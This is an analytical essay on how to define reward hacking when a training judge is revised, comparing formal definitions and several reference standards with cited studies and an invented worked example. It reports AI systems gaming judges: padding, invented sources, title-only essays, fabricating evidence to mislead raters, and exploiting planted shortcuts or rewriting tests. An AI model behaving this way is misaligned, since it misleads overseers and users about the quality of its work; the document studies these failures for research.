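# Which reference point defines reward hacking when the judge keeps being revised

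## What reward hacking is, and what its definitions leave open

Reward hacking happens when a machine learning system learns to score well on the measure used to train it without doing what its designers wanted that measure to track. The term comes from reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which a system tries something, receives a score, and shifts towards whatever scores higher. The early cases came from video games and simulated robots. Chatbots and coding agents now also go through a good deal of reinforcement learning after they learn to predict text, so the problem appears in products people use every day.

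Researchers call the system being trained the policy because they treat it as a rule for choosing outputs. Given a situation, such as a position in a game or a user's question, it assigns a probability to each possible output. The judge is whatever scores the outputs. In each training step, the policy produces several outputs, the judge scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring outputs more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. After many thousands of steps, the policy has the habits that the judge rewarded, and the designers' wishes have affected training only through the scores.

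The simplest judge is a formula that a designer writes by hand. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot arm that was meant to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. Its designers rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face, and it learned to flip the red block over. A human rater can also be the judge. In another example from the same source, a simulated hand learned to hover between the camera and the object, which fooled the rater into seeing a grasp. Because human raters are slow, developers often collect their opinions on a sample of outputs and train a second model, called a reward model, to predict those opinions and do the scoring. Other judges are language models that grade outputs against a written rubric, and suites of automated tests that a program passes or fails. Each of these judges measures a substitute for what the developers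 want. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) gives the examples of user ratings as a substitute for helpful conversation and passing tests as a substitute for working code. When a policy finds a way to score well on the substitute without doing what the developers want, training reinforces that behavior.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a small real case. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. OpenAI had trained its models for an optional "Nerdy" personality, using a reward signal designed to encourage a playful style. When staff compared outputs for the same task, they found that in 76.2% of the datasets this signal tended to score outputs with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than outputs without. The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and two thirds of its uses of "goblin", but the word also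 spread to other conversations. OpenAI eventually removed the signal and filtered the creature words out of its training data.

Reward hacking is passing the judge in force while failing some other standard, called the reference. The judge in force is the version that was scoring the policy when it learned the habit. That judge scored the goblins well, so calling them a fault requires a reference. In this case, the reference could be the playful style the designers had in mind at the start, or the later verdict of users and staff who had grown tired of goblins.

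Informal definitions usually specify the reference point with an adjective. Krakovna and colleagues refer to the "intended outcome", and *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) refers to the designer's "original goals". Krakovna and colleagues also admit that they have no objective way to distinguish a flipped Lego block from a welcome surprise such as Move 37, the move by the Go program AlphaGo that astonished human experts. An adjective may be enough while the judge stays the same, but designers revise judges, often because a policy has exploited one. There are then several versions of the judge (J1, J2, perhaps J3), and the designers' intentions may have shifted between them. The formal definitions are more exact, so it is worth checking whether they identify a reference point when the judge changes.

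### Hackable pairs

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. Their setting is an environment with finitely many states, all of them reachable, and finitely many actions, at least two. A reward function attaches a number to each action in each state. The value of a policy $\pi$, written $V(\pi)$ here to keep the letter J for judges, is the total reward that the policy collects on average, with later rewards discounted. Two reward functions $R_1$ and $R_2$ are hackable, relative to the environment and a set of policies, if that set contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

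$$V_1(\pi) < V_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad V_2(\pi) > V_2(\pi').$$

A pair is hackable when some change of policy raises one value and lowers the other, and unhackable otherwise. A change that raises one value and leaves the other unchanged does not make a pair hackable.

Their example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Suppose the true reward is 1 for each clean room. A proxy (a stand-in reward) that rewards cleaning only the attic and bedroom is unhackable, because switching from one set of rooms to another never raises the proxy reward while lowering the true reward. A proxy that rewards cleaning only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone earns more proxy reward than cleaning the other two rooms but less true reward.

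The central theorem concerns richer sets of policies. A reward function is trivial on a set of policies if every policy in the set has the same value under it. Two reward functions are equivalent on the set if they rank its policies in the same order. The theorem is that, in any such environment, if the policy set contains an open set, then any two reward functions that are both non-trivial and unhackable on the policy set are equivalent on it. "Open" means, roughly, that each policy's action probabilities can shift a little in every direction without the policy leaving the set. Policy sets that contain an open set include the set of all stationary policies (those whose choice depends only on the current state), the set of all policies within some fixed distance of the best achievable value, and the set of nearly deterministic policies.

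This is because a policy's value is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state, with the rewards as weights. Each reward function therefore sets a direction in which value increases over the space of these visit counts. If policies can vary a little in every direction, as they can in an open set, two reward functions that never disagree must point the same way, so they rank all policies alike. In the cleaning robot example, the proxy that ignores the kitchen was unhackable only because the robot either cleaned a room or did not. If the robot can instead clean rooms with some probability, the pair becomes hackable. The proxy gives 0.5 to a robot that cleans the attic half the time and 0 to one that always cleans the kitchen, while the true reward gives them 0.5 and 1, so the two rewards rank the robots in opposite order.

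The paper's abstract shortens the theorem to the claim that one of the two reward functions must be constant, and *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) repeats this version. It leaves out equivalent pairs, which matter when judges change because a revision that doubles every score alters no ranking and creates no opportunity for hacking. For finite sets of policies, however, Skalse and colleagues show that every reward function has a non-trivial partner that is unhackable with it but not equivalent to it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) points out that the proof also requires that the policies' visit counts not all lie on a single line, but treats the omission as minor.

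Suppose the two reward functions are two versions of one judge, where J1 rewards cleaning only the attic and J2 rewards cleaning all three rooms equally. The pair is hackable, and it stays hackable if the labels are swapped. If J2 is the standard, a robot that cleans only the attic has exploited a flaw in J1. If J1 is the standard (perhaps the owner really did want only the attic cleaned, and someone spoiled the scoring later), the robot at fault is the one that skips the attic to clean the other two rooms. Because the condition is symmetric, the definition establishes that J1 and J2 disagree but not which of them is the reference. Skalse and colleagues call this symmetry "counter-intuitive". They also define an asymmetric special case, simplification, in which one reward function only turns some of the other's strict preferences into ties. Simplification identifies the coarser of two judges,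 but the coarser judge may be the better or the worse one.

If the available policies include an open set and neither version is constant, the theorem implies that every revision that changes the ranking of policies at all produces a hackable pair. Hackability therefore doesn't distinguish a revision that closes a serious exploit from one that changes a minor preference about punctuation. On finite sets, small revisions may each produce an unhackable pair, but unhackability is not transitive, so the first and last versions in a series can still be hackable. Suppose J1 rewards cleaning the attic and bedroom, J2 all three rooms, and J3 the bedroom and kitchen, and the robot again either cleans a room or doesn't. Neither revision reverses any preference of the version before it, but J3 reverses J1's ranking of cleaning only the attic above cleaning only the kitchen.

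### Proxies that stop correlating

The definition of hackability requires only that a bad change of policy exist somewhere, and Skalse and colleagues say explicitly that this is far from guaranteeing that training will find it. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, wanted a definition closer to what happens in practice and set two requirements for it. It should exclude rewards that were never reasonable proxies. (Training on the exact negative of the true reward gives terrible results, but this is arguably not hacking.) It should also contain a threshold, so that merely mediocre results do not count. The paper meets both requirements with a base policy, an ordinary pattern of behaviour that the designer has in mind or that already exists, such as typical human driving or a language model before reinforcement learning.

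A proxy reward $\tilde R$ is an $r$-correlated proxy for the true reward $R$ if the two correlate positively over the states and actions that the base policy visits:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}\left[\frac{\tilde R - V(\pi_{\text{base}},\tilde R)}{\sigma_{\tilde R}}\cdot\frac{R - V(\pi_{\text{base}},R)}{\sigma_R}\right] = r > 0.$$

Here $V$ is the discounted average reward per step, and each $\sigma$ is a standard deviation under the base policy. Given such a proxy, reward hacking occurs when a policy $\pi$ optimized for $\tilde R$ earns less true reward than the base policy does:

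$$V(\pi, R) < V(\pi_{\text{base}}, R).$$

If an optimal policy for the proxy falls below the line in this way, the proxy is hackable.

In Laidlaw and colleagues' traffic simulation, a few autonomous cars share the road with human drivers. The true reward is the negative of everyone's total commute time, and the proxy is average speed. The two are correlated under ordinary driving, but optimizing speed teaches the autonomous cars to block the on-ramps, so that the motorway flows freely while the cars on the ramps wait forever. True reward falls from about −2,280 under the base policy to about −57,380. They found the same pattern in simulations of pandemic policy and insulin dosing, and in a language model trained on a reward model, where true reward fell from 16.37 to 9.16. The "true reward" in the language model experiment was a larger reward model. It was in effect a gold judge, which is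 a stronger judge that an experiment treats as the truth. They decided against training a policy on it directly for comparison, because they found that enough optimization could hack it too.

Unlike hackability, this definition has a direction, and *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), which applies it to reward functions under repair, describes it as the less strict of the two. But the direction depends on someone first choosing which reward to call the true one. If J1 is the proxy and J2 is the true reward, a policy that gained on J1 while dropping below the base policy on J2 is hacking. With the labels swapped, a policy trained on J2 is hacking if it drops below the base policy on J1. The correlation condition doesn't help choose between these labelings, because correlation is symmetric.

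The definition must also specify a base policy, which repeated training tends to change. Suppose a model starts with 10 units of true reward, training on J1 lowers that to 4, and a second round, on J2, raises it to 6. The final policy is hacking relative to the original model, but an improvement relative to the model that began the second round. By the end of the first round, J1 may also no longer correlate with the true reward on the policy's current behavior, which is the breakdown that Laidlaw and colleagues set out to capture. If that policy becomes the new base, J1 no longer qualifies as a proxy, so any further damage from J1 falls outside their definition.

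The goblins suggest how easily this can happen. OpenAI describes a loop in which developers reuse outputs from reinforcement learning as examples for later fine-tuning. It found many goblins in the fine-tuning data of GPT-5.5, which never shipped with the Nerdy personality. Anyone who uses the fine-tuned model as the base policy therefore has a baseline that already includes goblins.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, raise the related objection that the base policy is a free parameter. They argue that a policy can fall below a very good baseline without causing harm, and that a single baseline does not distinguish a policy just below it from one far below it. They add that hackability does not establish whether the policy that training produces is beneficial or detrimental. They are concerned with catastrophe rather than revision, but the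 gap is much the same. Both definitions compare two rewards precisely but leave the choice of standard to whoever applies them.

### The training reward and the task in the prompt

A second ambiguity is whose intention the standard expresses. So far, "reward hacking" has meant that a policy scores well with the judge that trains it by behaving in ways its developers would have preferred the judge not to reward. A common name for this is misspecified-reward exploitation. People also use "reward hacking" when a finished model cheats on a task set in a prompt, for instance by rewriting the tests its program should pass. This is task gaming, and it need not involve any reward. Rogero reports that in June 2026 the software company Cursor had an auditor model review 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8 Max on a coding benchmark. The auditor classified 63% of the successful solutions as retrieving a known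 answer rather than deriving one. The benchmark score was a measurement rather than a training reward, and the runs alone do not show how the model acquired the habit.

Task gaming and misspecified-reward exploitation often go together, since a policy that earns reward by cheating on tests in training is likely to cheat on similar tests afterwards. But flattery can earn high marks from human raters without breaking the rules of any stated task, and the goblins broke no rules either. Developers can also induce task gaming without a faulty judge, by training a model on documents about reward hacking. A transcript may be enough to show that a model cheated on its assigned task, but establishing misspecified-reward exploitation requires knowing what the judge rewarded, because it is a claim about how the policy came to behave as it does.

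The most important difference here between task gaming and misspecified-reward exploitation is whose intention they violate. Task gaming violates the user's. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* treats the prompt as a lossy summary of the user's latent intent and describes the failure as structurally identical to the one in training. That seems right about the structure, but in training the intention is the developer's, and the judge that changes between training rounds is also the developer's. From here on, "reward hacking" means misspecified-reward exploitation unless stated otherwise.

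When a developer has revised a judge several times, "the standard that the policy failed" could mean at least four things. Original intent is what the designers wanted when they set up the first judge, whether or not they wrote it down. The latest judge is the newest version when someone asks whether the policy failed. The idealized final judge is the one that would remain after every correction that information and reflection could justify. The counterfactual unexploited judge is the one the developer would have now if the policy's exploits had not shaped the revisions.

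## Why judges are revised, and one example scored against four references

How much these four standards differ depends on why the developers revised the judge. They may have found an error in it while their goals stayed the same, or their goals may have changed. The policy's own outputs may also have influenced the people or data that shaped the new judge. The scores alone don't distinguish these cases, because in each one an answer that used to score 8 may now score 3, or the reverse.

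### Corrected errors

A revision corrects an error if the designers would have agreed with the new verdict from the first day, had they seen the output. Kim, Park and colleagues (2025) describe a clear case in *Toward Evaluative Thinking*. They trained a small language model to write argumentative essays while a much larger one scored the essays against an expert's rubric. The small model learned to submit only a title, such as "Robots and the Future of Humanity: A Dilemma of Progress and Responsibility", and often received 4 or 5 points out of 5. Two repeat runs also failed. In matches judged by GPT-4o, the trained model ended with a chess-style rating of 706, compared with 889 for the untrained one. The same rubric gave good results with a smaller scoring model, so the flaw lay in the combination of rubric and scorer. Anyone who wants a model to write essays would reject bare titles, so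 revising the judge to fail them doesn't change the aim.

A correction should also be narrow, changing the verdict only on outputs that have the flaw. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes a model that increasingly claimed in its answers to have satisfied the grading rubric, even when the required derivation was missing. The researchers used keywords to find answers that made this claim and regraded them with a new prompt, which tells the judge to give no credit for the claim alone and to quote supporting text for each content criterion it marks as satisfied. The rubric's weights stayed the same. Corrections can also be continuous. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes a system, DR Tulu, that keeps adding negative rules to its rubric as new hacks appear in training.

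### Changed aims

When designers change their aim, the old judge may have been working correctly. Suppose a company wants thorough answers and builds a judge that rewards them, then learns that most of its customers read on their phones and would rather have two sentences. The judge's earlier verdicts were still right under the original brief. The best evidence of a changed aim is a dated decision, such as a new brief, together with designers who still agree that the old answers were good by the standard they had set. If nobody wrote down the first brief, a changed aim is easy to mistake for a correction, because people can sincerely describe a new wish as what they meant all along.

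A judge can become stricter without any change in the training goal. *AMARIS* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a system that revises a rubric during training and records each revision and the strategy behind it. A "defensive" update acts against bad behaviour, including hacks. A "curriculum advancement" update raises the standard once the model has mastered the easier requirements, and a "maintenance" update keeps the rubric stable. Raising the standard is useful because a rubric gives no training signal when every answer gets full marks. In *OPD Before RL*, after 600 training steps, all eight answers received full rubric credit on 41.2% of prompts. But the overall training goal is an input to AMARIS, and none of the three kinds of update rewrites it.

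Kim and colleagues also found that their essay rubric became stricter as it was revised. In their main method, another language model rewrote the rubric every ten training batches, using a sample of recent essays and their scores. When they scored 1,000 test essays under seven versions, from the starting rubric to the fortieth revision, the earlier versions tended to give higher marks, which they attributed to coarser criteria that were easier to meet. Some revisions had also blocked real hacks, including title-only essays and essays in Chinese, so a lower mark under a later version could reflect a corrected error or just a stricter standard.

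### Judges swayed by outputs

The policy's outputs can change a judge by changing what people approve of. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the reward is typically a model of human ratings. They gave people three minutes to check an answer about a long passage, or ten minutes to check a program, and compared outputs from before and after training. Approval rose by 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points depending on the set-up, while correctness barely improved. With a reward model built for the question-answering task, people approved 41.0% of wrong answers before training and 65.1% after. Approval of wrong programs rose by 18.3 points. The trained models had learned, among other things, to cherry-pick or fabricate evidence for wrong answers.

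The training reward stayed fixed in these experiments, so they show that outputs can persuade raters but not that a judge changed as a result. That would happen only if developers built the next judge from the misled raters' scores. Some training methods feed a policy's outputs back into its judge. *Evidence-Augmented Policy Optimization with Reward Co-Evolution for Long-Context Reasoning* (2026) describes a reward model that learns from a selection of the policy's outputs, after a filter removes those that fail a consistency check. The filter may well keep bad examples out, but a flaw that gets past it would influence the next round of scoring.

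Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, give a formal version of the difference between informing a judge and swaying it. They consider an agent that learns its reward function while also trying to maximize it. Let $h$ be the complete record of its actions and observations, and let $\rho$ be the learning process, which turns such a record into a probability for each possible reward function $R$. Let $\mu$ stand for a possible environment and $\xi$ for the agent's prior beliefs about which environment it is in. The learning process is uninfluenceable if some fixed rule $\eta$, which assigns probabilities to reward functions in each environment, satisfies

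$$P(R \mid h, \rho) = \sum_{\mu} P(R \mid \eta, \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h, \xi)$$

for every $R$ and every $h$. The agent's actions can then reveal which environment it is in, but they can't alter which reward function belongs to that environment.

Armstrong and colleagues illustrate this with a child who will become a banker or a doctor, depending on what one parent advises. Banking gives a reward of 10 and medicine a reward of 1. If the parents are certain to agree, asking either one just reveals a fact, and the process is uninfluenceable. If the mother is certain to answer "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose the career by choosing which parent to ask. The process is then riggable, meaning that the agent's behaviour shifts the reward function it can expect to end up with. If each parent's answer is an independent coin toss, the child can't improve the odds of hearing "banker",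 so the process is unriggable. It is still influenceable, because whenever the parents would disagree, the choice of parent determines the career.

Raters who discover an error are like the parents who agree, since the model's outputs only bring out what they would have thought anyway. Raters whose taste follows the outputs are closer to the parents who disagree. But while the child chooses whom to ask with the pay in mind, a model in ordinary training can steer raters without a plan, just by producing something they come to like. A developer who suspects that the outputs swayed the raters can show the disputed outputs to people who have seen little of the model's work, or give the original raters more time and the correct answer. If either group gives the old verdict, the outputs had probably swayed the original raters.

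### Telling the reasons apart

Before asking why a judge changed, a developer has to establish that it did, since the model may have changed instead. The usual method is to have the judge score something that has stayed the same. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) did this with about 1.26 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models, keeping only pairs of models whose versions never changed. In fourteen pairs that visitors judged often in both 2023 and 2024, the share of "both are bad" votes rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. It also rose for the same voter over time, so a change in who was voting can't be the whole explanation. Yet throughout 2024 the stronger model of a pair won the same share of decisive votes, so people had raised their standard for an acceptable answer without changing their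 minds about which answer was better.

This drift doesn't fit neatly under any of the three reasons. Nobody announced a new aim, and although outputs probably did influence the voters, the pattern fits general progress in chatbots better than exploits by any one model. When Chen and colleagues estimated the monthly drift from other models' pairs and subtracted it, the average trend on a model's own pairs fell from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) describes a similar correction for individual raters. Participants rated an unchanged control idea in both waves, and the researchers subtracted the change in that rating from each participant's later ratings of AI-generated ideas.

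*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) proposes a measure for rubrics whose wording stays the same while their meaning in use shifts. For a criterion $c_k$ at training step $t$, drift is one minus the correlation between the current scores and the scores at the start:

$$\text{Drift}(c_k, t) = 1 - \text{corr}\big(s_t(c_k, x, y),\, s_0(c_k, x, y)\big),$$

where $x$ is the prompt and $y$ the answer. Its validation in practice is still open. One weakness is visible from the formula, because a judge that takes a point off every answer leaves the correlation, and so the measure, unchanged. The voters on Chatbot Arena, whose rankings held steady while their standards rose, suggest that such shifts do happen.

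Even when a developer knows that the judge changed, the reasons may be mixed. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, watched nine practitioners grade a language model's outputs and set the criteria for an automatic grader. Five of them wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, which looks like correcting an error. The same five also reinterpreted existing criteria to fit what the model was doing. Two had required that all the names a model extracted from a text be proper nouns, but after seeing how often the model failed, they wanted to require this only of most names. Perhaps "all" had been too strict from the start, perhaps they decided that "most" was good enough for their purposes, or perhaps the model's failures had worn them down. The same doubt applies to the criteria that domain experts and lay users revised after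 seeing outputs in *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024).

An outside measure can help show whether revisions improved a judge. Wu and colleagues froze the final version of their rubric and trained a model on it from the start. That model scored 40.9% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions with known answers, while one trained on the first version scored 38.9%. Because the correct answers don't depend on the rubric, the gain, though small, is some evidence that the revisions as a whole improved the judge and did not just fit it to the model's habits. Questions of tone or length usually have no such answer key.

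### Five behaviours, three judges

This example and its numbers are invented. A company trains a question-answering model under three successive judges, J1, J2 and J3. Each scores answers out of 10, and the pass mark is 5. The first brief asked for full, definite and accurate answers.

J1 rewarded length too readily and couldn't check citations. Under J1 the model learned to pad its answers with repetition, to write long answers in which every paragraph was useful, and to cite sources that don't exist. A routine audit using answers written by people then found that J1 rewarded padding. Around the same time, the company decided that it preferred short answers. J2 corrected the padding flaw and applied the new preference.

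Later the company decided that the model should report when sources conflict instead of picking a side. Meanwhile, some of the model's answers happened to sound confident and leave out caveats that the evidence called for, and the raters labelling data for J3 came to like these answers. J3 therefore rewarded both reporting conflicts and sounding confident, and the model learned both habits.

For a behaviour $b$ and a reference $R$, the test is

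$$b \text{ is a hack if } J_{\text{in force}}(b) \geq 5 \text{ and } R(b) < 5.$$

Some experiments already use a test of this form. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) tracks an "overclaim fraction", the share of rubric criteria that the training judge passes and a gold judge rejects. The gold judge serves as the reference, although *Rubric Dropout* cautions that this judge is not ground truth.

| Behaviour | Learned under | J1 | J2 | J3 | Original intent | Counterfactual unexploited judge | Idealized final judge |
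|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Padding | J1 | 8 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Thorough long answers | J1 | 8 | 3 | 3 | 8 | 3 | undetermined |
| Assured tone without caveats | J3 | 4 | 4 | 9 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Invented sources | J1 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 1 | 8 | 1 |
| Reporting that sources conflict | J3 | 2 | 2 | 8 | 3 | 8 | 9 |

A real developer could measure only the scores from J1, J2 and J3 (the latest judge), and would have to estimate the last three columns. Every behaviour passes the judge in use, so each verdict depends only on the reference.

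| Behaviour | Latest judge | Original intent | Counterfactual unexploited judge | Idealized final judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Padding | hack | hack | hack | hack |
| Thorough long answers | hack | not a hack | hack | open |
| Assured tone without caveats | not a hack | hack | hack | hack |
| Invented sources | not a hack | hack | not a hack | hack |
| Reporting that sources conflict | not a hack | hack | not a hack | not a hack |

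The model learned to write thorough, long answers under J1, which gave them 8. Whether these same answers count as a hack depends on the reference. The latest judge, J3, gives them 3, so by that reference they are a hack. By original intent they are not, because the first brief asked for full answers and they score 8 against it. The company would have come to prefer short answers even without the model's exploits, so the counterfactual judge also gives the long answers 3 and they count as a hack again. The idealized judge's score is undetermined, because the company could learn everything relevant about its users, think it over for as long as it liked, and still reasonably settle on either length.

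The references also disagree about reports of conflicting sources because the company's aim changed. These reports fail the first brief because they are not definite, but they pass J3 because the company has since asked for them. If original intent is the standard, the model is hacking when it does what the company now wants. The example assumes that the company would keep this newer aim on reflection, which is why the idealized judge gives a 9.

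Padding is one of the corrected errors, and all four references count it as a hack. The counterfactual judge does so only because the audit used human-written answers. If the developers had noticed the flaw only by watching the model exploit it, the counterfactual judge, which is unaffected by exploits, might still give padding an 8.

The assured tone is the case in which the judge was swayed. J3 was in force when the model learned the tone and is also the latest judge, so the tone can't be a hack by the latest-judge reference. J3 would have to score it both at least 5 and below 5. The tone fails original intent because answers without the necessary caveats are definite but not accurate. The counterfactual judge gives it 4, as J1 and J2 did before the raters came to like it.

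No revision addresses the invented sources, because nobody has found that error yet. They fail under original intent and the idealized judge, which both require accuracy, but pass under the counterfactual judge, because undoing the influence of the model's exploits doesn't give the developers knowledge they never had.

Both revisions in the example have mixed causes. J2 combines a corrected error with a changed aim, and J3 combines a changed aim with a swayed judge. When J2 replaced J1, the score for padding fell from 8 to 2 and the score for thorough answers fell from 8 to 3. Someone who saw only the scores might well attribute both drops to the same fix. Before J2, the latest judge was J1, and neither behaviour was a hack by that reference.

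The latest judge and the counterfactual judge give different verdicts only on the assured tone, the one behaviour that won over the raters. Even that difference depends on the pass mark. If the company lowered it from 5 to 4, the assured tone would pass the counterfactual judge, no other verdict in the table would change, and the two references would give the same verdicts on all five behaviours.

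## Measuring against the designer's original intent

In the example, original intent had a single column of scores, which assumes the designers had one settled opinion about every answer. In practice, "what the designers wanted" can mean the brief they wrote, the cases they had in mind while writing it, or the purpose behind both, and the same answer can score differently against each.

### Brief, cases and purpose

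Under the written brief, a behaviour passes if it satisfies the text the designers wrote before training. Under the cases the designers had in mind, it passes if they had considered the situation and would have approved of the behaviour at the time. If they never considered the situation, this standard can't be used to judge the behaviour. Under the designers' purpose, a behaviour passes if it serves the reason they wrote the brief and cared about those cases. This standard also covers situations nobody had considered.

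An answer that reports a conflict between sources, leaving open whether a battery lasts four hours or nine, fails the first brief because it is not definite. If the designers had discussed a question like this one and agreed that the model should pick the better-supported figure, the answer also fails by the cases they had in mind. The purpose is harder to apply, because the word "definite" is compatible with at least two purposes. If the company wanted definite answers so that its customers could make good decisions, a customer who hears both figures is better off than one who hears only "nine hours". If it wanted to spare customers the work of weighing sources, the answer fails by the purpose too.

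Applying the brief requires only reading it, while applying the cases requires the designers' notes or memories. Applying the purpose requires facts the designers may not have had, such as what customers do with an answer, and a way to settle conflicts between aims. This last method is close to the one that defines the idealized final judge, which also corrects verdicts through information and reflection.

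In the example, judging by the designers' purpose can give the same verdicts as the idealized judge on all five behaviours. If the purpose was to help customers decide well, reporting conflicts is no longer a hack, but padding, invented sources and the assured tone still are. The thorough long answers, which pass the brief, become an open question, because either length could turn out to serve customers better. The two references still differ because the purpose keeps the designers' original aim, while an idealized judge may replace it. This difference matters less the more general the stated aim is, and "help our customers" is so general that almost no amount of reflection would lead a judge to replace it.

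### The case for original intent

The argument for using original intent has three premises. The designers form it before training, so the policy can't change it. It matches how researchers usually describe specification gaming. It also stays the same, so hacking rates can be compared across revisions of the judge. Each premise is true of some version of original intent, but none is equally true of all three versions.

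The point about fixity is probably the strongest. Krakovna and colleagues note that designers commonly assume the agent can't affect the specification of its task. But every specification exists physically, as a reward function on a computer or as preferences in someone's head, and an agent in the real world may influence both. They imagine a traffic system that could satisfy its users by giving good directions, or by nudging them towards destinations that are easier to reach. A policy can't change what its designers wanted before it existed, so the assured tone still fails original intent after it has won over J3's raters.

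The designer's original intent is fixed, but later accounts of it can be influenced by a model's outputs. The practitioners Shankar and colleagues observed reinterpreted their own criteria after seeing such outputs, and designers recalling their intent a year later are open to the same influence. A dated brief is the least exposed to it, while the designer's purpose is the most exposed because someone usually has to reconstruct it.

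A reference that nobody updates also has gaps wherever the designers failed to look ahead. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, illustrate this with an engineer, Alice, who wants a robot to reach a target and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She never thinks of lava, so her reward function contains no penalty for it, and a robot that maximizes the function may drive straight through. Their proposal is to treat the written reward as evidence of what Alice wanted and to interpret it in the light of the environments she had in mind. It assumes that she was likely to choose a reward that produces good behaviour in those environments:

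$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*, \tilde M) \propto \exp\left(\beta\,\mathbb{E}\left[w^{*\top}\phi(\xi)\;\middle|\;\xi \sim \pi(\xi \mid \tilde w, \tilde M)\right]\right)$$

Here $\tilde M$ is the environment Alice had in mind, and $\tilde w$ and $w^*$ are the weights in the reward she wrote and the reward she intended. A route through the environment is $\xi$, and $\phi(\xi)$ counts its features, such as how much grass or lava it crosses. The distribution $\pi$ gives the routes a robot would take if it followed the written reward, and $\beta$ measures how well Alice designs rewards. Given a prior belief about $w^*$, Bayes' rule inverts the formula to give a probability for each reward she might have intended.

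This comes close to making "the cases in mind" exact, and it shows where that idea fails. Alice's environment has no lava, so whatever weight $w^*$ puts on lava is multiplied by zero on every route. A reward that penalizes lava and one that ignores it therefore make her written reward equally probable, and observing it doesn't change the odds between them. Similarly, if the question-answering company's designers had pictured only questions on which the sources agree, J1 and its brief would carry no information about what they wanted when sources conflict.

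In simulated grids, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues combined this uncertainty with cautious planning, and the robot avoided lava even when its designer had built no indicator for it. Caution is a sensible way to choose a route, but a reference point has to classify what a policy has already done. If it treated every unforeseen behaviour as suspect, it would also flag the good ones.

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of surprising behaviour by AI systems, including a real counterpart to the lava. Researchers used reinforcement learning to train a controller for the magnetic coils of a tokamak, a type of fusion reactor. The controller kept the plasma stable for two seconds, which the physicists they worked with had thought impossible. It did this partly by using coils meant for a different purpose, which put a lot of mechanical strain on the machine. The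 physicists agreed that the strategy was new but asked the researchers not to use it again, because they feared it would eventually break the reactor. The researchers then removed those coils from the controller's options and retrained it.

The controller did what its written objective rewarded. The cases the designers had in mind can't be used to judge this behavior, because nobody who set up the training seems to have pictured a controller using those coils. The controller clearly failed the designers' purpose, since nobody wants to stabilize a plasma by wearing out the reactor. The people involved saw the missing constraint only after the result, but engineers already knew that using these coils was a bad idea mechanically and had never needed to tell one another.

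Another account in the collection has the opposite ending. The physicist Mario Krenn wrote a program to search for quantum optics experiments and assumed it could reach at most nine dimensions of entanglement with the resources he had allowed it. It found an arrangement with ten. He had not foreseen this result either, but it led to a published technique and several later discoveries. Only the designer's purpose distinguishes the tokamak controller from Krenn's program, so original intent can cover unforeseen behaviour only in its widest version, which is also the version closest to the idealized judge.

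The usual definition of specification gaming also supports the wider versions. Krakovna and colleagues define it as satisfying the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome, and Dharna and colleagues likewise contrast the specification with the behaviour designers intended. A written brief is a specification too. A model can satisfy "full, definite and accurate" to the letter with an answer no customer can use, so the brief can't always stand in for the intended outcome. If agreement with ordinary usage is a reason to choose original intent, it is mainly a reason to choose the cases or the purpose over the brief.

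Ordinary usage also tends to treat the designer as one person, even when there are several. The tokamak project had machine learning researchers who trained the controller and physicists who knew the machine, and companies often have larger teams with more varied aims. Suppose three designers of J1 would have scored a report of conflicting sources 2, 3 and 7 out of 10. With a pass mark of 5, the report is a hack by the average score, which is 4, and by majority, since two of the three designers would have failed it. It isn't a hack if a behaviour has to fail every designer's intent to count as one. If the third designer had given it a 10, it would have passed by the average, which would have been 5, but still failed by majority.

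Inverse reward design does not resolve disagreement among designers, because it assumes a single intended reward $w^*$. Given three designers' choices, it would treat their disagreement as uncertainty about one intention that none of them may have had. A developer could adopt a rule for combining the scores, but the rule would be part of the designers' original intent only if they had agreed on it before training.

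Comparability is the most practical of the three premises, and a test of finished models illustrates it. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) had language models play text games alongside a mock file system containing planted shortcuts, such as a hidden file with the solution or a bug in the game's source code. Each shortcut comes with a function that takes the model's observation and action and returns 1 if the model has used the shortcut and 0 if it has not, so a program can count the hacks without anyone interpreting the model's behaviour. The list of shortcuts is the same for every model, which makes the rates comparable. The rates, averaged over four types of hack, ranged from 8.5% for GPT-5.4 to 28.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast. However, the list contains only hacks that the researchers thought of in advance, so a model's rate would not include any other way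 it found to cheat.

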